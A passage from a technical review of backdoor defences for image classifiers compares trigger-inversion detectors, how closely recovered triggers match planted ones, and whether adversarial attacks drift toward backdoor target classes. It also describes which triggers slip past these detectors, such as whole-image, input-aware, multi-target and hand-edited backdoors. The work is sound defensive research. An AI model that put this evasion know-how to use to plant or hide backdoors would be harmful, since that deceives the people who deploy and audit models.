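Wang and colleagues suggested this change and tested it successfully on one digit model. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a detector around it, now usually called PT-RED. For each source class s and target class t, they look for the smallest perturbation v that sends at least a share π of the images from s into t:

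minimise d(v) such that C(x + v) = t for at least a share π of the images x in s

Here d is a norm, and pixel values outside the valid range are clipped to the nearest limit. Xiang and colleagues mostly used the L2 norm and set π to 0.8. There is no mask, so the perturbation can change a few pixels strongly or the whole image faintly.

The search starts with v = 0 and takes gradient steps that raise the average probability of t. It stops as soon as 80% of the images have flipped. It has no penalty on the size of v and relies on starting from zero and stopping early to keep v small. This removes the need to choose λ, but the result may not be the smallest possible perturbation.

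Ten classes give 90 pairs. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, so that an unusually small perturbation becomes an unusually large number. A backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine pairs, one for each source class. They set aside the nine largest reciprocals and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to the other 81, with a correction for the missing upper end. If G is the fitted probability that a clean pair's reciprocal is no larger than a given value, the chance that the largest of 90 clean reciprocals would be at least as large as the observed maximum r is

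p = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰

They report a backdoor if p is below 0.05. The exponent accounts for the number of pairs, while the anomaly index makes no similar adjustment for the number of classes. When they fitted the distribution to all 90 values instead of setting aside the nine largest, the detection rate for the main version of their method fell from at least 92% to about 50% or less.

Their main experiment used four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 networks. One group had a backdoor with a four-pixel trigger of L2 size 0.6 that the attacker trained on a single source class. Two had a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, with an L2 size of 0.2, trained on either one source class or all nine. The last group was clean. The ranges below cover five versions of PT-RED and four of Neural Cleanse:

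| Method | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, all sources | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-RED | 92–100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 36–56% | 16–64% | 88–100% | 72–96% |

The two chessboard groups are the clearest comparison because the trigger had the same form and size in both. Neural Cleanse detected nearly all of these backdoors when the trigger applied to every source class, but missed many when it applied to only one. PT-RED's results show that the target class was still close to the attacker's source class in those single-source models. Neural Cleanse missed this closeness because it measured the distance from all the classes together.

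The comparison is not entirely fair to Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues fixed λ at 1 or 1.5 and required only 50% or 80% of the images to flip, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted λ to reach 99%. Xiang and colleagues also did not test the pairwise version that Wang and colleagues proposed.

A trigger trained on one source class may also work on others, so a shortcut can extend to classes that the attacker never poisoned. Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and found it in many of their networks. When PT-RED identified the right target but the wrong source, the trigger still sent more than 88% of images from that source to the target.

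Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence for the gap. They trained 25 networks with a chessboard trigger of L2 size 1.2, six times the size they needed for a working backdoor. The perturbations for clean pairs averaged 1.24, so the trigger was about as large as an ordinary universal perturbation. Yet the perturbations recovered for the backdoored pair averaged only 0.10 and were still chessboards. The networks had learned to respond to a much fainter version of the trigger, which brought the target class about 12 times closer than the clean ones. The attacker's choice of a small, stealthy trigger therefore cannot explain this gap.

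The result does not contradict what Wang and colleagues found with large white squares. They enlarged the trigger and measured the mask, while Xiang and colleagues strengthened a pattern of fixed shape and measured the L2 norm. A network may respond to a faint copy of a whole pattern but not to a small piece of it.

PT-RED adds the same change to every image, while a patch that overwrites pixels changes each one differently. In a test with such a patch, the ordinary version of PT-RED failed, but a version that added the perturbation after the network's first convolutional layer succeeded. Xiang and colleagues also warn that two very similar clean classes may be as close as a backdoored pair, and that a trigger such as a pair of glasses may be larger than the perturbation for a clean pair.

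### How a poor search can hide the gap

Each search returns a pattern that works, so the pattern's size is an upper bound on the true distance, and a smaller pattern may exist. If the search misses a smaller pattern for the target class, the defender may miss a backdoor. If it misses smaller patterns for the clean classes, they look farther away than they are, which can create a false gap or widen a real one. Showing that clean classes are far away requires a lower bound on their distances, which these searches cannot provide. Defenders instead compare upper bounds and hope that the search is about equally good for every class.

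Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, showed how much the choice of search matters. They traced a weakness in Neural Cleanse to its multiplication of the mask by the pattern, m · Δ. When the mask is close to zero at a pixel, changing the pattern's colour there hardly affects the image, so the gradient gives little information about which colour would work. When the colour is wrong, enlarging the mask does not help either, and the penalty pushes the mask back towards zero. The search can therefore get stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves.

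Tao and colleagues removed the mask and gave each pixel value two variables, one for brightening and one for darkening. In the penalty, they passed each variable through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. As a result, the search tends to either leave a pixel unchanged or change it strongly, which reduces the number of changed pixels.

They then ran both searches on the same four published models with WaNet's warping trigger. The anomaly indices were:

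| Images | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Traffic signs | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA faces | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The new search detected all four backdoors that Neural Cleanse had missed. Both methods were tested on the same models, so the earlier failures did not show that the target classes lacked a small universal pattern. Tao and colleagues report that the networks had learned simple features, such as curly lines, from the warped images, and that the patterns Neural Cleanse found for the target class were as large as those for the clean classes.

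The improvement may not come entirely from better optimisation, because the two methods also measure size differently. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask values, so it can spread a small mask value over hundreds of pixels. Tao and colleagues approximate the number of changed pixels. The CIFAR-10 result is also close to the threshold. If clean norms were normally distributed, at least one of ten classes would have a norm low enough to give an index of 2.25 or more about 12% of the time.

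A better search also finds smaller perturbations for clean classes. Tao and colleagues looked for a pattern that would make an unpoisoned ImageNet network classify photographs of loggerhead turtles as "kangaroo". Neural Cleanse's pattern changed about 27,000 of roughly 50,000 pixels and worked on 28% of new turtle photographs. The pattern from their own search changed 822 pixels and worked on 70%. Better optimisation therefore measures each class's smallest perturbation more accurately, but it does not guarantee a wider gap between the target class and the clean classes, because the measured size may shrink as much for the clean classes as for the target.

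### The smallest adversarial patch

The turtle example works without a backdoor because the search does not depend on one. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that Neural Cleanse actually searches for the smallest adversarial patch for each class. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes from an existing model and places over part of an image to obtain a chosen label. Such patches exist for ordinary image classifiers if they are allowed to be large enough. In the extreme case, a patch could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class.

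On this reading, trigger inversion measures how vulnerable each class is to a patch and infers the cause of that vulnerability from the patch's size. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* identifies the unstated intuition behind this inference: adversarial patches for clean models are "big" compared with the image, while triggers are "small". This is an empirical claim about clean models, and it can be false even if every backdoored model has a very close target class. The 822 pixels in the turtle example make up only 1.6% of the image, although that pattern had to work on just one source class. A pattern that worked on all 999 other classes would probably need to be larger.

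A defender can also miss a backdoor if the network resists small patches in general, because its target class may then need a patch as large as a clean model would.

### What trigger inversion assumes about the target class

For Neural Cleanse, the assumption comes down to one inequality. Let D(t) be the size of the pattern that the search finds for the target class t, M the median size over all classes and S the spread. The method detects the backdoor if

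D(t) < M − 2S

A backdoored model satisfies this only if a single change that the search can produce moves nearly all the tested images into the target class. A trigger that works on only one source class may not meet this condition, and an Input-Aware trigger may not either, because it differs from image to image. The trigger also has to work reliably. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that the target class was a clear outlier when the attack success rate was high, but not when the rate was low, even though the trigger still had some effect.

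The change must also be small in the norm that the search penalises. *Checkerboard* (2026) used a faint trigger spread over the whole image and obtained anomaly indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a set of ImageNet classes. It attributes these values to the L1 penalty favouring patterns confined to a few pixels. For example, a uniform 10% blend has a mask norm of 102, well above the median of 64 in the traffic-sign run. But a trigger that covers the whole image can still be detected. Neural Cleanse found most of the all-source chessboards in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, and the smallest mask in *CLIP-Inspector* belonged to a Blended backdoor. The requirement applies to the smallest pattern that works, which may be much smaller than the trigger.

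Finally, most other classes must be clearly farther away, or the target class will not be an outlier. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. Every backdoored class still had a smaller norm than every clean one, but small norms had become too common to count as outliers. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a different failure. A single target class had clearly the lowest norm, but when the attack used several target classes, the norms were similar across all classes. One would expect this if each target class receives only some of the triggered images, because the trigger then no longer moves every image into a single class.

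The inequality concerns only universal distance. It does not require untargeted attacks to end up in the target class, or the recovered pattern to activate the backdoor.

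## How far universal perturbations reconstruct the trigger

A search can identify the right target class with a pattern that looks nothing like the attacker's trigger. The pattern may be a fragment of the trigger, a variant that activates the same backdoor, or a feature that ordinary members of the target class share. Only a fragment or a variant would support the claim that the perturbation works through the backdoor.

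### Starting the search from a universal perturbation

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) compute a targeted UAP for each class and use it as a first guess at the trigger. They did this because Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern, and they found that its search mostly adjusts the mask and leaves the pattern almost unchanged. If the random pattern contains nothing like the trigger, it tends to stay that way. They expected a UAP to contain traces of the backdoor from the start because it is computed from the model itself.

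The UAP for a class t takes about 300 clean images, or 500 for ImageNet. The perturbation v starts at zero. The algorithm goes through the images one at a time and skips any that v already sends to t. For each of the others it looks for the smallest extra change r that completes the move:

minimise |r| in the L2 norm such that C(x + v + r) = t

It approximates r by treating the decision boundary near the image as flat. It then adds r to v, pulls the result back if it exceeds a size limit, and repeats the passes until v fools at least 60% of the images.

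The next stage splits v into a mask m and a pattern Δ whose product equals v, and refines both for up to 500 steps to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) − SSIM(x, x′) + |m|

Here x′ is the image with the masked pattern applied, as in Neural Cleanse, and SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look. The defender then compares the L1 norms of the refined patterns. In one network with a BadNets trigger, the pattern for the target class had a norm of 4.49, while those for the other classes averaged 53.76.

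### Results on 240 models

Xu and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse and with *TABOR* (2019), another form of trigger inversion, which scores candidate triggers with an extra measure to weed out incorrect ones. Of the 240 models, 175 had a backdoor. Each method detected the following numbers:

| Backdoored models | Number | Universal Soldier | Neural Cleanse | *TABOR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
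| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 100 | 98 | 93 | 92 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets patch | 45 | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor | 15 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Universal Soldier detected 171 of the 175 backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse detected 148 and TABOR 143. In their conclusion, Xu and colleagues instead report 157 of 160, which would fit if they left out one group of 15 models. TABOR wrongly flagged one of the 65 clean models, and the other two methods flagged none.

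Most of Universal Soldier's advantage comes from the Input-Aware models. On the other 160 models, it found only eight more than Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet, it did not find smaller patterns than Neural Cleanse. For a 20 by 20 patch, its patterns for the target class had an average norm of 461, against 277 for Neural Cleanse.

The Input-Aware result is surprising because these models ignore triggers made for other images. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the better starting point. But the recovered patterns had an average norm of 0.13, equivalent to changing one colour value in one pixel by about an eighth of its range. So small a change seems unlikely to redirect most images, and they do not report how many images the patterns redirected. Their method identified the right class in all 15 models, but that is weak evidence that an Input-Aware backdoor has a small universal perturbation. Neural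 Cleanse's average norm on the same models was 0.0, so its search probably collapsed to an empty mask.

The tests were also narrow. The 240 models covered three architectures and three attacks, all with a single target class, and none of the triggers was a blend or a warp. In additional tests on traffic signs, Universal Soldier detected 25 of 30 backdoored models, while both older methods detected all 30. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of fewer than ten images per class.

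Another possible reason is that starting from a UAP reduced the norm much more for clean classes than for the target class. In clean traffic-sign models, the average norm was 181 with Neural Cleanse and 40 with Universal Soldier, which starts from a UAP. For the target class of a model with a 2 by 2 patch, the norm only fell from 13 to 11. The ratio of the clean norm to the target norm therefore dropped from about 14 to less than 4.

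Xu and colleagues also suggest saving time by reusing one UAP for several models with similar architectures. But a UAP computed on one model cannot contain traces of another model's backdoor, so if reuse works, the UAP must help as a starting point for some other reason. Perhaps any pattern that already influences a network is a better start than random noise.

### Size, place and internal effect

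Wang and colleagues compared recovered and true triggers directly in their six backdoored models. The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the attackers' own triggers. The search optimises for success, so this rate alone is little evidence of resemblance, and they also examined each pattern's size, position in the image and effect on the neurons that respond to the trigger.

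For the last comparison, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The top 1% were enough for the backdoor to work even with all the other neurons set to zero. They then measured the average activity of these top neurons on 1,000 images. In the digit model it was 1.19 for clean images, 4.20 with the recovered pattern and 4.74 with the true trigger. The recovered pattern produced (4.20 − 1.19) / (4.74 − 1.19), or 85%, of the increase caused by the true trigger. The last column below gives the same calculation for each model.

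| Model | True norm | Recovered norm | Same place? | Share of the trigger's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | yes | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | yes | 87% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | yes | 84% |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171 | yes | 68% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311 | no | 40% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574 | no | 45% |

In the first four models, which have BadNets triggers, the recovered patterns appeared where the attacker had put the trigger, and they produced most of its internal effect. This was true even in PubFig, where the pattern was less than a third of the trigger's size. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered patterns appeared elsewhere, looked different and produced less than half of the trigger's internal effect, but they sent nearly all images to the target class.

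These activations come from late in the network, so some of the shared activity may just reflect the target label. Real photographs of the target person would have been a useful control, but Wang and colleagues compared the triggers only with clean images in general.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by pruning, or switching off, the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern and checking whether the true trigger still worked. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the layer's neurons brought the success rate of both patterns close to zero. In the Trojan Square model, the same amount of pruning reduced the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The two patterns evidently reached the same class through partly different neurons.

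A filter that flagged inputs with high activity in the recovered pattern's neurons had a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

Even if the search reconstructs one trigger faithfully, the model may contain others. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, all identical white squares with the same target class but in different positions. One run of the search recovered and removed only one of them. After three rounds of search and repair, all nine had success rates below 5%.

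### Comparing universal and per-image perturbations

If a backdoor offers a short route into the target class, a perturbation for one image might take the same route as a universal one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this idea in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*. For each class k, they look for a single mask and pattern that changes the labels of images from other classes but not those of images from k. They also compute a separate perturbation for each image that sends it to k, then measure the cosine similarity between the second-to-last-layer features of the image's two altered versions.

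The similarities were close to 1 for the target class in backdoored models, and scattered around 0 for the other classes and for every class in clean models. With a fixed cut-off of 0.7, the detector correctly classified 82 of 85 backdoored models and 84 of 85 clean ones. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 48 backdoored models and 54 clean ones. It did much better in Xu and colleagues' tests, so its low scores here may partly reflect the set-up.

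The two perturbations could produce highly similar features without both using the backdoor. The universal search accepts any wrong label, while the per-image search accepts only k. For a clean class, the two altered images may therefore end up in different classes, which would be enough to make their features differ. For the target class, both probably end up with the target label, which would make their late features similar with or without the backdoor. The experiment is better evidence that an untargeted universal search tends to lead to the target class than that both perturbations work the same way inside the network.

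The signal also weakened when the backdoor worked less reliably. The detector's AUC was 0.99 at a poisoning rate of 10%, but fell to 0.82 at a rate of 0.5%, where the triggers succeeded only 30% of the time. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

In another experiment in the same work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues started from photographs or random noise and looked for small changes that would make the network's neurons as active as possible, without aiming for any class. In backdoored networks, the changes showed the shape of the trigger, sometimes in a different colour or position, while in clean networks they looked like noise. This is good evidence that a trigger leaves a strong trace that a defender can recover without knowing the target class, at least for the small shapes and watermarks in these tests.

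### Why only part of the trigger comes back

The penalty on size explains some of the missing pixels. Once a pattern moves nearly all the images into the target class, extra pixels add to the penalty without improving the result, so the search removes them. For example, if 12 of the 16 pixels in a white square are enough, the search drops the other four.

The network may also have learned a loose version of the trigger. Ordinary poisoned data contains no correctly labeled images with a slightly altered trigger, so nothing in training forces the network to distinguish the exact trigger from similar patterns. Wang and colleagues recovered many non-white pixels from models whose triggers were plain white squares. They suggest that the most effective pattern for such a model may differ slightly from the attacker's. The difference was larger in the Trojan Attack models, whose triggers work by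 exciting particular neurons that many other patterns might also excite.

A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter that has learned the trigger will also respond to it in other places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their recovered triggers appeared in different positions from the originals.

A search can also find features of the target class instead of the trigger. If the target is "airplane", a picture of wings may work as well as the attacker's patch. Xu and colleagues tested this on a small digit classifier by removing the penalty on the mask. The search produced features of the digits for clean classes and the trigger for the target class. The trigger was evidently the stronger feature in this simple task, but they expect the two to be closer in strength on harder tasks. In a face recognition example from *Isolate Trigger*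 (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Neural Cleanse produced something like the target person's face.

A pruned or distorted trigger still works through the backdoor, but a picture of wings may work without the backdoor. The norm of the pattern does not distinguish between these cases.

### How much a trigger can change and still work

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, argue that a backdoored model generalises from the attacker's trigger to a distribution of valid triggers, so a defence that recovers only one pattern will miss most of them. They therefore trained a generative model to produce this distribution, and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

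The experiments in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) show that someone without the trigger can exploit a poisoned classifier, although researchers often assume otherwise.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, measured how well a backdoor generalises from one trigger to others. They poisoned the training data with a single trigger and then tested the model on variants that had never appeared in training. Most of the variants differed from the trained trigger only along a limited set of directions in pattern space. The results for a CIFAR-10 network were:

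| Patterns at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 99.5% |
| Variants optimised to have similar internal features | 97.1% |
| Random variants, keeping only those with similar features | 93.5% |
| Random variants with no such selection | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the chosen directions | 10.1% |

Selecting random variants by their features raised the success rate from 75% to 93.5%, so internal features matter beyond the pattern's general form. Feng and colleagues describe the 10.1% in the last row as close to chance.

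They also give a sufficient condition for a variant to work. Suppose the target class leads every other class by a margin γ at the average features of images with the trained trigger. If no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance in feature space, moving a distance ρ from that average can reduce the lead by at most 2Lρ. An image with the variant therefore gets the target label if its features are within a distance ρ < γ/(2L) of the average. The condition restricts features rather than pixels, so two patterns that look quite different can both satisfy it.

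The experiments show which kinds of change the backdoor tolerates, but not how large a change, because they did not vary the distance from the trained trigger step by step. The 97.1% is probably higher than a typical backdoor would achieve, because Feng and colleagues had optimised the trigger to give tightly clustered features well inside the target region. Most of the older attacks they tested lost more of their success when the trigger changed.

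### Whether exact recovery matters

A defender may not need an exact copy of the trigger to repair a model. Wang and colleagues repaired models by unlearning. They retrained each model on a sample of its training images, adding the recovered pattern to a fifth of them but keeping the correct labels. After one pass through the sample, the true triggers worked on at most 6.7% of images, compared with at most 1.4% when the models were retrained with the true triggers instead.

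In the four BadNets models, retraining on clean images alone left the triggers' success rates above 93%, so the recovered patterns were responsible for the repair. In the two Trojan Attack models, the same retraining reduced the rates to 10.9% and 0%, so successful unlearning is much weaker evidence that the recovered patterns matched the triggers.

Sun and colleagues argue that recovering the exact trigger matters, although they acknowledge evidence against their view. They cite Qiao and colleagues, who observed that recovered triggers often look unlike the originals even when the defender has found the right class. They also cite BAERASER, a defence that, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), recovers trigger patterns with Qiao and colleagues' generative method and then unlearns them. According to Sun and colleagues, unlearning can bring the attack success rate below 30%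 even with random images in place of the trigger, provided the defender knows the target class. That is a large reduction, but an attacker could still use the backdoor.

They are mainly concerned with newer attacks that hide the trigger among the ordinary features of the image, where an imprecise search may return the target person's face and miss the trigger. To avoid this, their method pushes each image away from its current class instead of towards a chosen one. It also compares the suspect model with a clean model trained on the defender's data and searches only the regions where the suspect model responds differently.

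They support the argument with a correlation between the accuracy of the recovered trigger and the success of the repair. The pixel difference below is the average difference between the recovered and true triggers:

| Model and trigger | Pixel difference | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, several patches | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Digits, one patch | 0.005 | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, one patch | 0.022 | 0.13% |
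| Faces, coloured square | 0.071 | 0.22% |
| Digits, stripes over the whole image | 0.229 | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole image | 0.290 | 2.60% |

The two columns rise together without exception. But the datasets and triggers also change from row to row, and the two worst results both involve stripes across the whole image, which may be harder to recover and to remove. Even the least accurate copy was enough to reduce the attack success rate from 100% to 2.6%.

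Sun and colleagues' comparison with other methods also shows that a pattern can reliably cause misclassification without resembling the trigger. On the face model with the coloured square, GangSweep, which uses a generative network to produce candidate triggers, produced a pattern with a pixel difference of 0.56 that still caused misclassification 97% of the time. Neural Cleanse's pattern had a pixel difference of 0.15 and caused misclassification 99% of the time. These rates count any wrong label, so they do not establish that the patterns led to the target class.

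Sun and colleagues' search also found effective patterns for clean models, which had no planted trigger to recover. On digits, traffic signs and faces, these patterns sent between 74% and 90% of images to a single class. A better test of their argument would be to repair copies of the same backdoored model with recovered triggers that differ in accuracy, including the faces that Neural Cleanse produced. They report repair results only for the triggers that their own method recovered.

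## Where ordinary per-image attacks land

The labels that clean images receive under an untargeted attack show whether a backdoor draws adversarial perturbations towards its target class. If the misclassified images were spread evenly over the wrong labels, the target class would receive about 11% of them on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These shares fall slightly if the count includes images that already belong to the target class or whose predicted label the attack fails to change.

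Published counts for a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10 range from 1% to more than 40%.

### What steers an untargeted attack

PGD follows the gradient of the loss on the correct label y. For the usual loss, −log F(x)_y, that gradient is

∇L = Σ F(x)ᵢ · ∇( Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)_y ), summed over every wrong class i

Each term pushes the image towards one wrong class, with a weight equal to the probability the model already gives that class. Suppose a network, given a photograph of a dog, assigns "cat" a probability of 4% and "airplane" 0.1%. At the start of the attack, the push towards "airplane" is as strong as the push towards "cat" only if the airplane score rises relative to the dog score 40 times as steeply as the cat score does.

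A backdoor can therefore create a steep route to its target class that an untargeted attack never takes, because the model gives that class almost no probability on clean images. However, the formula describes only the start of the attack, since the probabilities change after every step. PGD also keeps only the sign of each gradient value.

### Evidence for drift

Mu and colleagues planted WaNet backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks, using each of the ten classes as the target in turn, and examined 10,000 adversarial images. For every choice of target, the backdoored network classified at least 40% of the images as the target class, about four times an even share. A clean network spread its labels almost evenly across the classes.

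When the experiments used a different target class, the most common label changed with it. This was a valuable control because, with "airplane" as the only target, a high count might just mean that "airplane" is easy to reach in any CIFAR-10 network. Mu and colleagues also found the pattern in all-to-all models, where the trigger changes class i to class i + 1. One popular class cannot explain that result, because the favoured label depends on the original image's class.

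They give less evidence outside CIFAR-10. They report that the target label also dominated on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, but the 40% figure comes from CIFAR-10, and the most common of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 labels could have a far smaller share. They also used different attack settings for each backdoor, which could make the drift look stronger than it would under one fixed limit if the settings were chosen to suit each trigger.

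Niu and colleagues repeated the test under both L2 and L-infinity norm limits, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack as well as PGD. They report the same pattern each time, so the drift in their networks is probably not specific to PGD. They also found the pattern on full-size ImageNet photographs, although they used only ten of the 1,000 classes.

Both groups then asked whether the adversarial images resemble triggered images inside the network. Niu and colleagues measured L2 distances between features at the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the features of a backdoored model's adversarial images were 0.75 to 0.97 from those of triggered images, depending on the trigger, and 1.60 to 2.64 from those of adversarial images made on a clean model. Niu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial images and the trigger activate the same neurons.

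The comparison does not establish that, because features this late in a network tend to be similar whenever the labels agree. Many of the backdoored model's adversarial images have the same label as the triggered images, while the clean model's have many different labels. A more informative comparison would use ordinary photographs of the target class, or an earlier layer.

### Hand-edited weights

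In all of these models, the attacker planted the backdoor through training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, instead edited the weights of an already trained network. They looked for neurons they could switch off without losing accuracy, and raised the weights leading into them until the neurons responded very differently to clean and triggered images. They then connected those neurons to the score of the target class. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by less than about 3 percentage points.

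Hong and colleagues report that their edited models show no "misclassification bias", a side effect that earlier work linked to poisoning. If that holds generally, a backdoor can work without attracting other errors, and the drift that Mu and colleagues saw must come from how poisoned training changes a network.

This may be because, when editing the network, Hong and colleagues adjust the bias of each chosen neuron so that its activity on clean images is close to zero. They do this to protect the backdoor from further training on clean images, which then produces almost no gradient for the edited weights. The same adjustment probably hides the backdoor from an untargeted attack. A neuron that is firmly off on a clean image does not respond to a slight change in the pixels, so the gradient at that image does not reflect the path through that neuron.

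### A ResNet-18 without drift

Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on backdoored ResNet-18 networks and found that, on CIFAR-10, the target class was among the labels that came up least often. With a WaNet backdoor, only 1.03% of the images were classified as the target class, roughly a tenth of what an even split across classes would give.

They explain this by saying that PGD crosses the nearest decision boundary, and that the backdoor region is not near most images. But in the same WaNet model, a targeted attack with the same size limit reached the target class from almost every image, so the class was within range. The formula above suggests that even when the target class is close, PGD may instead reach a class to which the network already assigns a higher probability.

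A share of 1% is far below what an even spread would give. Abad and colleagues always used class 0, "airplane", as the target and give no label counts for their clean networks, so the cause is unclear. The backdoor may have made "airplane" a less common result, or networks trained this way may rarely mistake anything for an airplane even without a backdoor. Either way, their result shows that a defender cannot rely on label counts from an untargeted attack to find the target class.

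### Vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD on backdoored vision transformers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and models. They tested several triggers at three poisoning rates, always with class 0 as the target. Besides BadNets, Blended and WaNet, the triggers included TrojanNN (the Trojan Attack), SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, and BPP, which reduces the number of colour shades. Their counts give the following shares of 3,200 perturbed images that received the target label:

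| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% | CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14% | 15% | 20% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| Blended | 21% | 18% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TrojanNN | 18% | 20% | 18% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| SSBA | 17% | 17% | 16% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| WaNet | 11% | 35% | 38% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| BPP | 32% | 59% | 21% | 29% | 31% | 41% |

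Every CIFAR-10 figure is at or above the even share of 11%, and Karayalçin and colleagues describe these results as closer to those of Niu and colleagues. But the figures for Blended, TrojanNN and SSBA hardly change when the poisoning rate rises tenfold. Perhaps "airplane" attracts between 15% and 20% of perturbed images in these transformers even without a backdoor. However, the figures would also stay flat if the backdoor already worked fully at a 1% poisoning rate. Telling these explanations apart requires counts from an unpoisoned transformer, which Karayalçin and colleagues do not report.

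WaNet provides better evidence of drift because its share rises from 11% to 35% as the poisoning rate goes from 1% to 5%, with the same architecture and target class. BPP has the highest share on CIFAR-10, at 59%, but its share is lower at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 1%, so more poisoning does not always mean more drift.

On CIFAR-100 with a 10% poisoning rate, per-image attacks land in the target class less often than an even spread would predict for three of the six triggers (Blended, TrojanNN and SSBA). The target's share is above even for BadNets (7.6%) and WaNet (4%), but Karayalçin and colleagues do not regard this as special attraction, because other classes in the same models receive similar shares. A defender who looked for the most common label would have no reason to pick out the target.

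The backdoor may still have some effect in these cases. On CIFAR-100, the BadNets share rises from 0.6% at the lowest poisoning rate, where the trigger works 40% of the time, to 7.6% at the highest, where it works 86% of the time. This suggests that the backdoor makes its target class a more common result, though not the most common one. The models may also differ for other reasons, since each comes from a separate training run.

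Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the drift is largely confined to datasets with few classes, except with stealthy triggers. When PGD can exploit the trigger, drift can still be large on datasets with many classes. With BPP, 41% of the CIFAR-100 images went to the target class, about 40 times the even share. With SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, 70% went to the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 4% did at a rate of 5%.

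### Do the perturbations follow the backdoor direction?

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether the perturbations that reach the target class use the backdoor. At each layer of the transformer, they computed the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the change that each perturbation causes in the features of the class token. This token is an extra element that collects information from the whole image, and the transformer uses it to make the final prediction.

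This similarity score needs to be compared between images that reach the target class and images that end up elsewhere, because some perturbations resemble the trigger's shift, or its opposite, whichever class the image ends up in. For example, in the first layer of the CIFAR-100 models with an SSBA trigger, nearly all perturbations scored around −0.6.

The table gives the average scores at layer 9 of 12 for three CIFAR-100 models with a poisoning rate of 5%. The last column is for attacks that start with triggered images. A negative score there means the perturbation reverses the trigger's shift.

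| Trigger | Clean images that reach the target class | Clean images that reach another class | Triggered images that return to their true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.64 |
| WaNet | 0.67 | −0.04 | −0.74 |
| BPP | 0.80 | 0.21 | −0.80 |

With WaNet and BPP, the perturbations that lead to the target class closely follow the backdoor direction, while the others follow it much less closely or not at all. The gap is already clear at layer 6, well before the last layers, where a shared label alone would make features similar. This is the best evidence in these studies that an untargeted attack can find and use a backdoor it was not designed to find.

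The BadNets perturbations do not follow the backdoor direction at layer 9. Their average score rises to 0.27 in the last layer listed, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute mostly to the shared label. They reason that PGD can imitate a faint trigger within its size limit but cannot reproduce a visible patch.

A low score could also mean that the test is insensitive. Information about a fixed patch reaches the class token later than information about a faint trigger, so in the early layers the class token may contain little that a perturbation could match. The last column shows that by layer 9, attacks that start from triggered BadNets images do reverse the backdoor direction, with a score of −0.64. The direction therefore does represent the trigger at that depth, and the perturbations of clean images reach the target class without using that direction.

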